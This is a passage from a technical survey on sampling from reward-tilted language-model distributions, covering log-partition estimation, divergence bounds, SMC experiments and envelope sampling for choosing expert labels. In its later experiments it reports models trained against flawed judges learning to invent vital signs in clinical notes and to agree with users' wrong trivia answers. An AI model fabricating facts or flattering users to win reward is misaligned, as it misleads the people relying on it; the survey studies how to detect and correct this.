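Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, replaced FlowRL's learned log Z_φ with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7B model's average math accuracy was 36.2% with the random numbers and 35.6% with the learned values. They conclude that the network estimating log Z_φ learns almost nothing useful in a few hundred training steps.

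The test is weaker evidence on whether an accurate constant would help. FlowRL trains on fairly recent samples from its own model, so errors in the constant mostly add noise. That noise was also small relative to the reward term, which is +15 or −15 when half the responses in a group are correct.

However, the learned network may make training unstable. In a public log of a FlowRL run, 55 of 421 steps had gradient norms above a million, while GRPO's gradient norm averaged 0.24. FlowRL also failed to converge on two larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

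Liu and colleagues therefore average r/β − log(π_θ/π_ref) over the responses already sampled for each prompt, where π_θ is the model that generated them. The expected value of this average is J(π_θ)/β, which equals log Z − KL(π_θ ‖ π*), so what they call a Monte Carlo estimate of log Z is too low on average until the model reaches π*. In the toy case, the expected value would start at 0.75, the mean reward, and rise to 1.232 as training succeeds.

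GFlowRL reached 40.9% on the same math benchmarks. It scored 37.0% without clipping large errors, so most of its lead over FlowRL comes from the clipping. Even without clipping, its average gradient norm was only 0.6, which supports the view that the learned constant caused the gradient explosions.

### The mean reward in place of the constant

A simpler estimate appeared in January 2025 in the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, used policy mirror descent, which trains in rounds and takes the latest model, π_old, as the new base model each time. They first estimated β log Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) over sampled responses, as in Ẑ, then reported that the plain average reward r̄(x) also works well. The loss becomes the average of

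[r(x, y) − r̄(x) − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_old(y | x))]²

over responses from π_old. Their justification is that β log Z approaches the mean reward as β goes to infinity. Huang, Jiang and colleagues credit this report and its successor, Kimi K2, with the earliest uses of this kind of loss that they know of.

At small β the two quantities are far apart. Take a yes/no reward, a success rate of 0.1 and β = 0.1. Then

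log Z = log(0.9 + 0.1 × e¹⁰) ≈ 7.7

while the mean-reward version gives 0.1/0.1 = 1.0. With the exact constant, the target log-ratio is 2.3 for correct answers, which makes them about ten times as likely, and −7.7 for wrong ones. With the mean reward, the targets are 9 and −1. No model can meet them, because correct answers would have to become 8,100 times as likely when they already have a probability of 0.1. Training has to settle for a compromise.

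### An extra penalty

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out this compromise in February 2026. Write ρ(y) for the ratio π(y | x)/π_old(y | x). Minimizing the loss under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 gives

β log ρ(y) = r(x, y) − r̄(x) − βκ ρ(y)

where κ is set by the constraint. The exact solution subtracts the same β log Z from every reward. Here the subtracted amount grows with ρ(y), so the responses that gain the most are held back the most. The same condition describes the maximum of

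E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_old) − (βκ/2) χ²(π ‖ π_old)

Replacing the constant with the mean reward is therefore equivalent to adding a χ² penalty. In the example κ is about 0.94, and at the solution the χ² term is nearly twice as large as the KL term. Solving the equation at β = 0.1 shows how much one exact round of training changes the success rate:

| Success rate before | log Z | Mean reward/β | After, exact constant | After, mean reward |
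|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4 | 0.1 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 99.96% | 75% |
| 50% | 9.3 | 5.0 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

The extra caution is greatest on hard prompts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues derive the same solution differently. They show that the mean-reward loss equals the unbiased loss plus β² KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)². The added term pulls the model back toward π_old, and taking more samples doesn't remove this bias. Increasing β removes it but requires more rounds.

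When samples are few, the mean reward is less sensitive to chance than an estimate of log Z. If a prompt has 16 responses and the constant for each is estimated from the other 15, then in the 10% example there is a 21% chance that none of the 15 is correct. In that case, the estimate of log Z is 0 instead of 7.7, and the target for a correct answer rises from 2.3 to 10, which multiplies the answer's probability by 22,000 instead of 10. The mean-reward target rises only from 9 to 10.

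### Experiments with the mean reward

Xu and colleagues trained two models on math problems, with 16 responses per prompt and rewards of +1 and −1. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. GSPO is a variant of GRPO designed for mixture-of-experts models. For the mean-reward method, the table shows results at the best temperature tried.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
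|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Gradient steps on fresh samples only | 18.5% | – |
| Mean reward | 19.6% | 44.0% |

On the bigger model, the mean-reward method showed a large gain over GRPO but no such gain over GSPO. On the smaller model, it did about as well as training on fresh samples and was about 4.5 times as fast per token, because it generates responses in large batches. Its scores at β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 were 19.6%, 17.6% and 19.6%, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

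Training with the estimated log Z was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β. The χ² penalty only partly explains why training with the mean reward is more stable. With rewards of ±1, β = 0.02 is equivalent to β = 0.01 with rewards of 0 and 1. At that temperature, one exact round with the mean reward raises a 10% success rate to 99.996%, almost the same as with the exact constant. The penalty matters more for prompts with a 1% success rate, which the same round raises only to 74%. On easier prompts, the stability more likely comes from smaller estimation errors and from stopping each round long before the optimum.

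Because each round starts from the latest model, the tilt compounds, as in repeated rounds of QRPO. The target keeps moving toward pure reward maximization, so the distance to any one π* is no longer a natural measure of success.

### The trained model as a sampler

A trained model generates a response in one pass, without scoring any candidates. But its distribution π_θ differs from π* because of errors in the constant, limited data, limited capacity and early stopping. Running the model longer doesn't reduce this difference, whereas a particle or Markov chain sampler can get closer to π* with more particles or steps.

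The trained policy π_θ falls short of the optimum π* on J by β KL(π_θ ‖ π*), but calculating this gap requires log Z(x), the quantity these methods avoid. The main results reported for them are accuracies, win rates and diversity scores. Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence from the base model for a task with a known reward function, and DPO had the highest reward at every divergence. The plot ranks the methods but doesn't show how much higher π* would be.

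The expected reward can rise without the model approaching π*. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6. Even with exact gradients, gradient ascent on J with a small β raises the expected reward at every step of an initial phase while driving the probability of that response down to an exponentially small value. The probability then takes exponentially many steps to recover.

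Liu and colleagues ran one of the few direct checks, on an artificial target with three separate peaks. After 500 steps, samples from both FlowRL and the version with random constants were close to uniform and missed the peaks. Both methods had raised math accuracy by more than 12 points.

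## Measuring how far a sampler is from its target

Benchmark scores don't reveal whether a sampler matches π*, and a direct calculation of the distance runs into the normalizing constant again. If q is the sampler's output distribution, the two KL divergences are

KL(q ‖ π*) = E_q[log(q(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β] + log Z(x)

KL(π* ‖ q) = E_π*[r(x, y)/β − log(q(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] − log Z(x)

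The average in the first formula is −J(q)/β, which ranks samplers but doesn't show how close any of them is to π*. The second formula also requires samples from π*. For a particle sampler, even q(y | x) is intractable, because it is a sum over every set of particles that could have produced y.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), on the learned envelopes described earlier, calls the total variation distance intractable and instead compares the rewards of SMC outputs with those of exact samples from rejection sampling. The distance between the two reward distributions never exceeds the distance between the response distributions, so a large value proves that the sampler is inaccurate. However, the sampler can still be inaccurate when the value is small. In the earlier example where the value head overrates the letter a, every output has the same reward, so the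 reward distributions match even though the distance between the response distributions is 0.98.

### Bounds from above and below

Zhao and colleagues trap log Z between two averages. The lower bound is the average of log Ẑ over ordinary SMC runs, which is too low by Jensen's inequality. The upper bound requires an exact sample from π* for each run:

1. Place the exact sample in a random slot among the N particles. It always continues with its own next token, while the sampler extends the other N − 1 particles as usual.
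2. At each resampling step, keep one copy of the exact sample's prefix and draw the other N − 1 particles by weight. The exact sample can win additional copies.
3. Compute Ẑ from the weights of all N particles.

The average of log Ẑ over these runs is at least log Z. To see why, let Q(S) be the probability of an ordinary run S, including all its tokens and resampling choices. A run with a planted sample has probability P(S) = Q(S) Ẑ(S)/Z, which sums to 1 because Ẑ is unbiased. Taking logarithms of the ratio gives

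KL(Q ‖ P) = log Z − E_Q[log Ẑ]

KL(P ‖ Q) = E_P[log Ẑ] − log Z

Neither divergence can be negative, so the two averages lie on either side of log Z.

The gaps between the bounds and log Z also limit how far the sampler's output distribution q is from π*. Choosing one particle by weight gives a sample from q in an ordinary run and an exact sample from π* in a planted run. Discarding the rest of the run cannot increase the KL divergence between the distributions of the two kinds of run. The gap below log Z is therefore at least KL(q ‖ π*), and the gap above is at least KL(π* ‖ q). The sum of the two divergences is at most the difference between the bounds, which can be computed without knowing log Z.

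In the toy case with four responses, log Z is 1.232. Sampling from the base model without intermediate resampling gives these bounds:

| Samples per run | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.55 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.224 | 1.240 | 0.016 |

With one sample, the gaps equal the two divergences between the base model and π*, 0.482 and 0.531. With two samples, the divergences between the output and π* add up to 0.50, less than the 0.63 in the table.

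### How a missing mode escapes the lower bound

KL(q ‖ π*) averages over what the sampler produces, so what the sampler leaves out hardly affects it. The earlier sampler, for example, keeps the proportions of π* among responses 1, 2 and 3 but never produces response 4. With this sampler as the proposal, every importance weight is 2.42, the sum of the products for the first three responses. Every run then gives log Ẑ = 0.885, with no variance and the largest possible effective sample size. None of these figures shows that the sampler is missing 29% of the target.

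Suppose the sampler produces response 4 once in a million draws. With 1,000 samples per run, the lower bound stays near 0.89. But the planted sample is response 4 in 29% of runs, and its weight of about a million raises log Ẑ to 6.9 in those runs. The upper bound is therefore about 2.65, far enough above the lower bound to show that the sampler is a poor match for its target.

The planted sample must come from π*. If a developer planted an output of the faulty sampler that never produces response 4, both bounds would equal 0.885, and their agreement would be misleading. The upper bound also holds only on average, so a handful of exact samples can miss a small mode. In their main test of the bounds, Zhao and colleagues used 20 runs per estimate, each with a randomly chosen exact sample. Twenty samples have only an 18% chance of including one from a mode that holds 1% of the target's probability.

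That test used the ten-token toxic stories described earlier. Zhao and colleagues gave stories that missed the classifier's threshold a weight of 10⁻¹⁶ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. When importance sampling from the base model found no qualifying story, its lower bound on log Z was about −36, which is essentially the logarithm of that arbitrary weight. If one in 200,000 of the base model's stories qualified, log Z would be about −12.

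### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling gives exact samples when the weight has a known upper bound and enough of the base model's samples are accepted. Collecting 2,000 exact samples took several hours for the milder toxicity target, which uses the classifier's probability as the weight, and less than an hour for one-star reviews.

Simulation is another source of exact samples, which Grosse and colleagues introduced in 2015 as part of bidirectional Monte Carlo. The evaluator draws a response first and then the observation on which the target depends. The exact samples for the infilling task come from this method, where the observation is the ending. Each ending has only one exact sample, and the evaluator can't choose the ending, so Zhao and colleagues report averages over 2,000 random endings.

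The upper bound requires exact samples, which are harder to get from sharper targets. Zhao and colleagues had none when they raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power for stories of up to 200 tokens, so they had no upper bound. Rejection sampling is valid in principle, since the tenth power of a probability is at most 1, but it would accept a story rated 50% toxic only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Their evidence for this target is one coherent story that the classifier rated about 88% toxic. A small β causes the same difficulty for exp(r/β). The two-sided check is therefore mostly available for targets that users can already sample from the base model, if slowly, where it can still validate a faster sampler.

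### Learned samplers against PPO

With a close estimate of log Z, Zhao and colleagues could estimate both divergences for any model whose output probabilities they could compute. They set log Z to the midpoint of bounds from 500 samples, used that value for every method, and averaged over 2,000 samples each from the model and the target. The table gives their results for 20-token stories under the milder toxicity target. The methods are the same as in the earlier comparison on sentiment and infilling.

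| Method | KL(q ‖ π*) | KL(π* ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Soft Bellman | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |

PPO, the reinforcement-learning baseline, is closest to the target by KL(q ‖ π*), the divergence it minimizes, and so has the lowest regret on J. By KL(π* ‖ q), it is farther from the target than contrastive learning and DPG. The contrast is sharper when the task is to fill a gap of two tokens. PPO then nearly ties with contrastive learning on KL(q ‖ π*), at 0.52 against 0.47, but its KL(π* ‖ q) is 1.09, with a margin of error of 0.34, against 0.25 for contrastive learning. PPO would produce this pattern if it dropped some of the target's modes, although the divergences don't identify which responses are missing.

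An error in log Z would raise every value in one column and lower every value in the other by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking within a column, and it cancels when the two columns are added. The sums are 2.18 for contrastive learning, 2.21 for DPG and 2.30 for PPO, so on this task the three methods differ more in the kind of error than in its total size.

### Switching prompts

Golowich and colleagues see problems with judging SMC by these bounds. The gap between the bounds is only an upper bound on SMC's error and may be much larger than the error itself, and it is small only if SMC is already accurate. The method also gives no comparable figure for best-of-n, whose output probabilities are hard to compute.

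They instead built a task with a target that is easy to sample. The base model is Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target π* is the same model with another prompt. The final weight of a text is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt. The exact value of a prefix is the same ratio computed for that prefix, and Z is 1 by construction.

Golowich and colleagues measure error by scoring texts from SMC and from π* with the language model, once under each prompt. At every position, they compare the average log-probability of the token in the two sets of texts, and they add up the absolute differences. This discrepancy is zero for a perfect sampler, but it could also be zero for a wrong distribution whose averages happened to match, so it is a weaker test than total variation distance. They chose it partly because they didn't expect SMC to get close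 to π* as a whole distribution with so few particles.

Their experiments vary the two quantities in their SMC error theorem separately. To test the accuracy of the value function, they used the same story prompt for the base model and the target, so that only the value function could cause errors. Each of 50 value functions favored the story in a different style, such as a news article, with a bias that faded to zero by the last token. They ran SMC 200 times for each value function, generating 64 tokens with 32 particles. The discrepancy correlated at 0.81 with the KL divergence, at token 32, from the prefixes of π* to those that the value function favors. They used KL because estimates of the χ² divergence in the theorem were too noisy. Other sets of prompts and a weaker bias gave similar results.

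The base model is exact in this experiment, so a single particle without guidance would have no error. The correlation therefore shows the harm from a misleading value function rather than the benefit of a good one.

The coverage experiment gave SMC the exact value function and varied the target prompt, with 32 tokens and 32 particles. The discrepancy again rose clearly with KL(π* ‖ π_ref) per token, which served as a proxy for token-level coverage. Part of this relationship comes from the measure itself. For a sampler that returned base-model texts, the discrepancy would be at least KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*), so it would also grow as π* diverged from π_ref. The result is consistent with the theorem but supports it less strongly than the first experiment does.

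A third experiment varied the number of particles from 2 to 128. SMC's error fell as the number of particles grew, and SMC consistently did better than both token-by-token guidance and best-of-n. The χ² divergences in these tests were far larger than the number of particles, so SMC evidently sometimes works even when the theorem's error bound is too loose to be informative.

### Mathematics: more accurate but further away

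Golowich and colleagues then studied mathematics problems, where the target is the base model conditioned on a correct answer. They used a small Qwen2.5 model as the base model and a process reward model with 7 billion parameters as the value function. They ran SMC with 32 particles and resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens for MATH500 and up to 128 for the AIME competition problems. They cut each block at the last line break, period or similar mark, because the reward model's scores were often wrong for text that stopped mid-sentence or mid-formula.

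Over 100 runs of each method per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and more accurate on most problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which could have hidden large losses on some problems. However, the two methods used equal numbers of samples but not equal computation, since SMC calls the reward model after every block while best-of-n calls it once per solution. SMC also returned its highest-scoring particle instead of choosing one by weight, so its output would not have followed π* even with a perfect value function.

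In an experiment on ten MATH500 problems, researchers varied the reward model's temperature to make its scores more or less extreme. At each temperature, they estimated the χ² divergence from the prefixes of π* to those that the scores favor, and measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen final particle. A larger divergence often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what they expected from their theory.

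Golowich and colleagues suspect that extreme scores eliminate more wrong partial solutions but also eliminate some correct approaches, which makes the χ² divergence very large. A small example shows that this can happen. Suppose 10% of base-model solutions use correct approach A, 10% use correct approach B, and 80% are wrong. Under π*, A and B each have probability 1/2. If the reward model scores A at 0.6, B at 0.3 and wrong solutions at 0.1, tilting by these scores gives a correct solution 53% of the time, with a χ² divergence of 1.1. Making the scores more extreme by raising their odds to the fourth power increases the success rate to 99.9%, but B's share falls to 4% and the divergence rises to 5.9. The explanation fits the data, but they didn't test it directly, and ten problems are a small sample.

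They conclude that a theory of accuracy on such tasks should address whether a sampler covers some part of π*, not whether it reproduces all of it. Losing approach B doesn't matter to a user who needs one correct answer, but it does to a developer who wants varied test cases or an estimate of how often a model produces harmful text.

*Uniform Race* (2026) reports total variation distance and accuracy separately, and points out that a sampler's accuracy differs from that of π* by at most the total variation distance between them. If π* produces only correct answers, a sampler within 0.1 of it is right at least 90% of the time, but one at distance 0.5 may be right every time. With a learned reward, π* can be less accurate than the base model, and a sampler closer to π* then gives worse answers.

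## What approximation error does to the guarantees

A developer who could sample exactly from π* would get four guarantees:

- **Reward for a given KL.** No distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher expected reward.
- **Expected reward.** As *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves, the gain over the base model is exactly β times the sum of the two KL divergences between π* and the base model. In the toy case this is 0.531 + 0.482 = 1.013, the rise from 0.75 to 1.763.
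- **Bad outcomes.** Low-reward responses become exponentially rarer.
- **Diversity.** Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model.

The third guarantee follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that Z(x) is at least exp(E[r]/β), where E[r] is the base model's average reward. If every response in a set A has a reward at least g below that average, then

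π*(A) ≤ π_ref(A) × exp(−g/β)

With g = 1 and β = 0.1, the tilt divides the probability of A by at least 22,026. A harmful kind of response that the base model produces 2.2% of the time then has probability at most one in a million under π*.

All four guarantees weaken when a sampler's output distribution q only approximates π*.

### Expected reward and the trade against KL

Suppose q is within total variation distance δ of π*, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The probability that the reward exceeds any given threshold differs by at most δ between q and π*. Integrating this probability over thresholds from 0 to R_max gives the expected reward, which therefore differs by at most δR_max. In the toy case, δ = 0.01 reduces the gain of 1.013 by at most 0.03.

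A KL error of ε = KL(q ‖ π*) lowers the objective J by exactly βε. No distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model as q can beat q by more than βε in expected reward, because every distribution π satisfies E_π[r] ≤ β log Z(x) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref), and q falls short of this bound by βε. For normal rewards, best-of-100 has a KL error of 0.49 relative to the tilted distribution with the same divergence from the base model, where β = 0.37. The product, 0.18, is the gap between the tilted distribution's average reward of 2.69 and best-of-100's average of 2.51.

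In tests on safety and summarization, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* found that best-of-n came close to the best possible reward at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. The paper estimated the best possible reward as a weighted average over base-model samples. This average cannot exceed the highest reward in the sample, so it is too low at small β, where the true gaps may be larger.

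### Rare bad outcomes

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under π*, and a sampler is within 0.01 of π* by some measure. The highest probability the event can have under q depends heavily on the measure:

| Guarantee | Highest probability under q |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance ≤ 0.01 | 1.0001% |
| KL(q ‖ π*) ≤ 0.01 | 0.16% |
| χ²(q ‖ π*) ≤ 0.01 | 0.01% |
| q(y)/π*(y) ≤ 1.01 for every y | 0.0001% |
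| KL(π* ‖ q) ≤ 0.01 | 1.0% |
| π*(y)/q(y) ≤ 1.01 for every y | 0.99% |

In the example above, exact sampling would cut harmful responses from 2.2% to one in a million. If an approximate sampler is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the target distribution, which is excellent by the standards of this literature, the rate is only guaranteed to fall to about 1%.

A bound M on the ratio q/π* is far more useful here, because it keeps the event's probability below M in a million. Some samplers have such a bound. If a value head is always within a factor of 1 + ε of V*, token-by-token guidance makes no response more than (1 + ε)^(2H) times as likely as π* does. For ε = 0.01, that factor is 7.3 at 100 tokens but about 440 million at 1,000. In Metropolis–Hastings with independent base-model proposals, starting from a base-model response, the largest ratio's excess over 1 is multiplied by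 at most 1 − 1/C_∞ at each step.

Other samplers have a useful limit on how much they can raise a response's probability above the base model's. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, however wrong the reward is. If the base model produces a certain kind of response once in a million samples, best-of-100 produces it at most once in 10,000. SMC with N particles can multiply a response's probability by up to N at each round of selection, so three rounds with ten particles can make a response up to 1,000 times as likely.

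What a sampler returns when it fails also matters. Suppose a rejection sampler gives up 1% of the time and returns an ordinary base-model response. In the example where 2.2% of base-model responses are harmful, about 0.022% of the sampler's output would then be harmful. Returning a fixed refusal instead would eliminate these harmful responses.

Some methods guarantee a limit on average harm instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adds a limit on expected cost to the KL-regularized objective. The method subtracts a multiple of a cost model's score from the reward and sets the multiplier on a small calibration set. If costs lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.001 still allows one response in 1,000 to have the maximum cost. A total variation distance of 0.01 could raise the average cost to 0.011, eleven times the limit.

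### Coverage and diversity

The last row of the table shows why coverage guarantees don't limit harm. They bound the opposite ratio, π*/q, which ensures that good responses remain reachable. Suppose q returns a sample from π* half the time and the worst possible response the other half. q then gives every response at least half the probability that π* does, but half of its outputs are bad.

The average-case theorem for backtracking by Rohatgi and colleagues is a guarantee of this kind. They show that it becomes useful when combined with best-of-n, in which the developer runs the sampler repeatedly and returns the highest-scoring response. This combination gives low regret in expected reward relative to π* if the final scores are reliable.

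Coverage is also the guarantee that best protects diversity. Suppose π* spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 correct answers. A sampler q can give ten of them zero probability and still be within 0.01 of π* in total variation distance, with KL(q ‖ π*) just over 0.01. A finite bound on π*/q for every response rules this out.

### What the methods guarantee

The table lists the guarantees from the earlier sections. A dagger marks a condition that developers generally cannot verify or measure for real text. "Distance" means total variation distance from π*.

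| Method | Assumption | Result | Cost as length H grows | Does the error vanish with more compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Known upper bound on the reward | Exact samples | Exponential in the worst case | There is no error |
| Soft best-of-n | Finite average coverage† | KL(π* ‖ q) at most χ²/n | Exponential in the worst case | Yes |
| Best-of-n | Known reward error† and coverage† | Bound on regret in true reward | Exponential for a fixed KL per token | No, n changes the distribution it samples |
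| Best-of-Poisson | Uniform rewards | Distance at most 0.06 (numerical) | No direct dependence | No |
| χ² sampler | Known reward error† and coverage†, to set β | Near-optimal regret in true reward | No direct dependence | Only relative to its own target |
| Token-by-token guidance | Value head within a factor of 1 + ε everywhere† | Distance at most √H log(1 + ε) | One pass | No |
| SMC | Bounded token-level coverage† and average value error† | Distance at most √(H² C_act (C_χ² + 1)/N) | Particles grow as H² in the bound | Yes |
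| Twisted SMC | Twist is positive wherever needed | Unbiased Ẑ for any N | Depends on the twist | Yes, in the limit |
| Metropolis–Hastings with base proposals | Bounded worst-case coverage† | Distance at most (1 − 1/C_∞)^k | Exponential in the worst case | Yes |
| Backtracking | Value head within a factor of 1 + ε everywhere†, exact final rewards | Distance at most δ | About H² steps | Yes |
| Backtracking, average error | Small average value error under π*† | Coverage only | About H⁵ steps | Not proved |
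| Trained policy | Data on every response and a perfect fit† | The optimum is π* | One pass | No |

The limitations marked with daggers are serious in practice. Golowich and colleagues call token-level coverage "essentially impossible to compute", even in an experiment where they could sample from π* directly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best β for the χ² sampler depends on coverage and reward error, both of which may be unknown. Other guarantees, such as the accuracy of twisted SMC's samples, hold only in the limit.

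Rejection sampling is the main exception to these problems. Its samples are exact whenever the reward bound is valid, and the developer can tell from the acceptance rate how much compute it needs.

### Sampling accurately for the wrong reward

All these guarantees take the reward r as given. If the true reward is r_true, the KL-regularized objective under the true reward is

J_true(q) = β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ π*) − E_q[r − r_true]

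where Z(x) and π* both belong to the reward model r. The first term is the same for every sampler. The second is the sampler's error, and the third is how much the reward model overrates the sampler's own output. A rough sampler does better than an exact one whenever it reduces the overrating by more than β KL(q ‖ π*).

This happens in the earlier example where one response in 10,000 is bad but overrated. At β = 0.01, best-of-100 has a total variation distance of 0.68 from π*, yet it loses only 0.011 to sampler error. Exact sampling returns a bad response 69% of the time and best-of-100 only 1%, so the overrating is 0.68 lower for best-of-100. J_true is therefore 0.89 for best-of-100 and 0.22 for the exact sampler.

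*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the gap between tilting by the true reward and tilting by an imperfect one can grow exponentially with the reward error and with 1/β. Averaging several reward models closes the gap if their errors are unbiased and cancel out, but not if the models have the same errors.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes that earlier analyses assume a reward model of a given accuracy instead of deriving that accuracy from a finite set of human preferences.

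Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, analyze learning and sampling together. In each of T rounds, a learner generates a response, observes a noisy reward for it and updates its estimate of the reward function. Its regret in a round is β KL(q ‖ π*), where π* is the distribution tilted by the unknown true reward. One of their algorithms tilts by the highest plausible reward of each response. Up to logarithmic factors, its total regret is at most

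min(√(DT), D/β)

where D measures the complexity of the possible reward functions. At a fixed β, the total therefore grows only logarithmically with T in standard settings. This is because an uncertainty of w in the reward costs about w²/(2β), whereas in ordinary reward maximization it costs about w and the total grows like √T. Tilting by any other estimate within the plausible range adds a factor of exp(1/β) to the bound for rewards between 0 and 1, which is 22,026 at β = 0.1.

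The theorem assumes exact sampling, and Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh leave approximate sampling to future work. Even after the learner knows the reward perfectly, a sampler with a fixed KL error of ε loses βε on every response. The total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds T and eventually exceeds any logarithmic loss from learning.

### Envelope sampling

In October 2026, Dandapanthula and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the reward error before tilting. A developer has a cheap judge j, such as a language model with a scoring rubric, and can afford expert labels for only a few responses. The developer uses these labels to correct the judge, then trains the base model against the recalibrated reward r. The developer must therefore decide which responses the experts should label.

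Labeling ordinary base-model responses can miss the problem. A judge may be accurate on typical responses but overrate a rare kind, and training then makes that kind common. The alternative is to draw the responses from another distribution ρ. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the regret on J_true is at most

(1/(2β)) × C_ρ × Var_ρ(r_true − r)

The variance measures the recalibrated judge's remaining error on responses from ρ. Only the variance of this error matters, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilted distribution. The factor C_ρ is the largest value of the ratio p/ρ for any distribution p on the path from π_r (the base model tilted by r) to the base model tilted by r_true.

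The proof expresses the regret as β KL(π_r ‖ π_true), and this divergence as an integral of the variance of r_true − r along the path. Each variance is at most C_ρ times the variance under ρ.

The developer doesn't know r_true, so the method guards against every reward function in some class around the judge. The envelope distribution gives each response the highest probability that any of these rewards would give it after tilting, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. No other ρ has a smaller worst-case ratio, by a classical theorem of Shtarkov.

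Suppose π_j, the base model tilted by the judge, gives two answers probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the judge may have misjudged the difference between their rewards by up to 3β, their true probabilities could be as high as 0.995 and 0.691, respectively. Normalizing these maximums gives an envelope of 0.59 and 0.41, for which the worst-case ratio of true probability to sampling probability is 1.69. Sampling from π_j itself has a worst-case ratio of 6.9 because it would rarely select the second answer for labeling.

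For the class used in the paper, the judge's error has a standard deviation of at most m under π_j and a range of at most S. A response with probability s under π_j then gets the envelope weight

w(s) = 1/(s + (1 − s) exp(−σ(s)/β)), with σ(s) = min{m/√(s(1 − s)), S}

The weight is larger for rarer responses. There are two ways to sample from the envelope:

- Draw from π_j and accept each response with probability exp(−S/β) w(s).
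- Train the base model on the judge's score plus a bonus of β log w(s).

Rejection sampling can take far too many draws when S/β is large, up to 2.5 × 10⁴⁵ per accepted sample in one set of simulations. Training on the bonus reproduced the envelope in all 1,458 small test runs with natural gradients, but in only 1,026 with the Adam optimizer and sampled gradients. Dandapanthula and colleagues have not demonstrated this training method on a neural language model.

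They also prove a result for a simple setting in which the judge overrates K bad responses, with total probability p under the base model. Labeling a response corrects the judge only on that response. Sampling from the envelope finds all K with on the order of K log K labels, and no distribution can do better by more than a constant factor. Sampling from the base model takes about 1/p times as many labels.

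### Clinical notes and flattering answers

The first experiment trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from doctor–patient conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness, so it rewarded notes that included plausible but invented vital signs. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note included invented numbers for blood pressure and four other vital signs, and the judge gave it full marks.

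GPT-5.6 Terra labeled eight notes in place of the human expert, and GPT-5.6 Sol used these labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The table shows results after 64 DPO updates, over three runs.

| Source of the labeled notes | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.651 | 1.6% | – |
| Base model | 0.589 | 15.1% | 6.72 |
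| Judge-tilted model, π_j | 0.680 | 0.5% | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 4.62 |

After 128 updates, the gap between base-model and envelope labels had widened. The rate of invented vital signs was 19.8% with base-model labels and 1.0% with envelope labels, and quality was 0.563 and 0.658, respectively. The experiment clearly supports looking for errors among the outputs that training will lead to. It doesn't support the envelope's reweighting, since plain samples from π_j did at least as well, and 17 of the 24 notes chosen by each method were the same.

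The settings also depart from the theory. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so the judge's error has a range of at most 2. But with S = 2 and β = 0.1, nearly every long note would get the same weight, because its probability is far below exp(−20), and the envelope would be almost identical to π_j. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead allowed S to be as high as 256 and tuned it so that the sampler accepted about 80% of notes.

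The second experiment removed sampler error. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only that answer or the correct one. With two possible responses, the tilted distribution is easy to compute exactly. The judge rewarded agreement with the user.

The base model alone was wrong 3.1% of the time. Exact tilting by the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 6% at β = 1, 38% at β = 0.25 and 90% at β = 0.125. At β = 0.25, labeling 256 draws from the base model lowered the error rate only to 33.5%, compared with 4.8% for draws from π_j and 2.1% for draws from the envelope. Labeling all 116 answers took an average of 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from π_j and more than 14,000 from the base model.

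The reweighting made the largest difference in a simulation where the judge overrated four rare bad responses by different amounts. Sampling from π_j mostly turned up the most overrated of the four, and the regret stayed above 3.4 with up to 64 labels. When the samples came from the envelope instead, the regret fell below 0.2 with 64 labels.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward lies in the chosen class around the judge, which developers usually can't verify. It also assumes that training reaches the tilted distribution exactly. The clinical experiment instead used a short DPO run, so it tests the idea of the method but not the theorem.

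### Does distributional accuracy matter?

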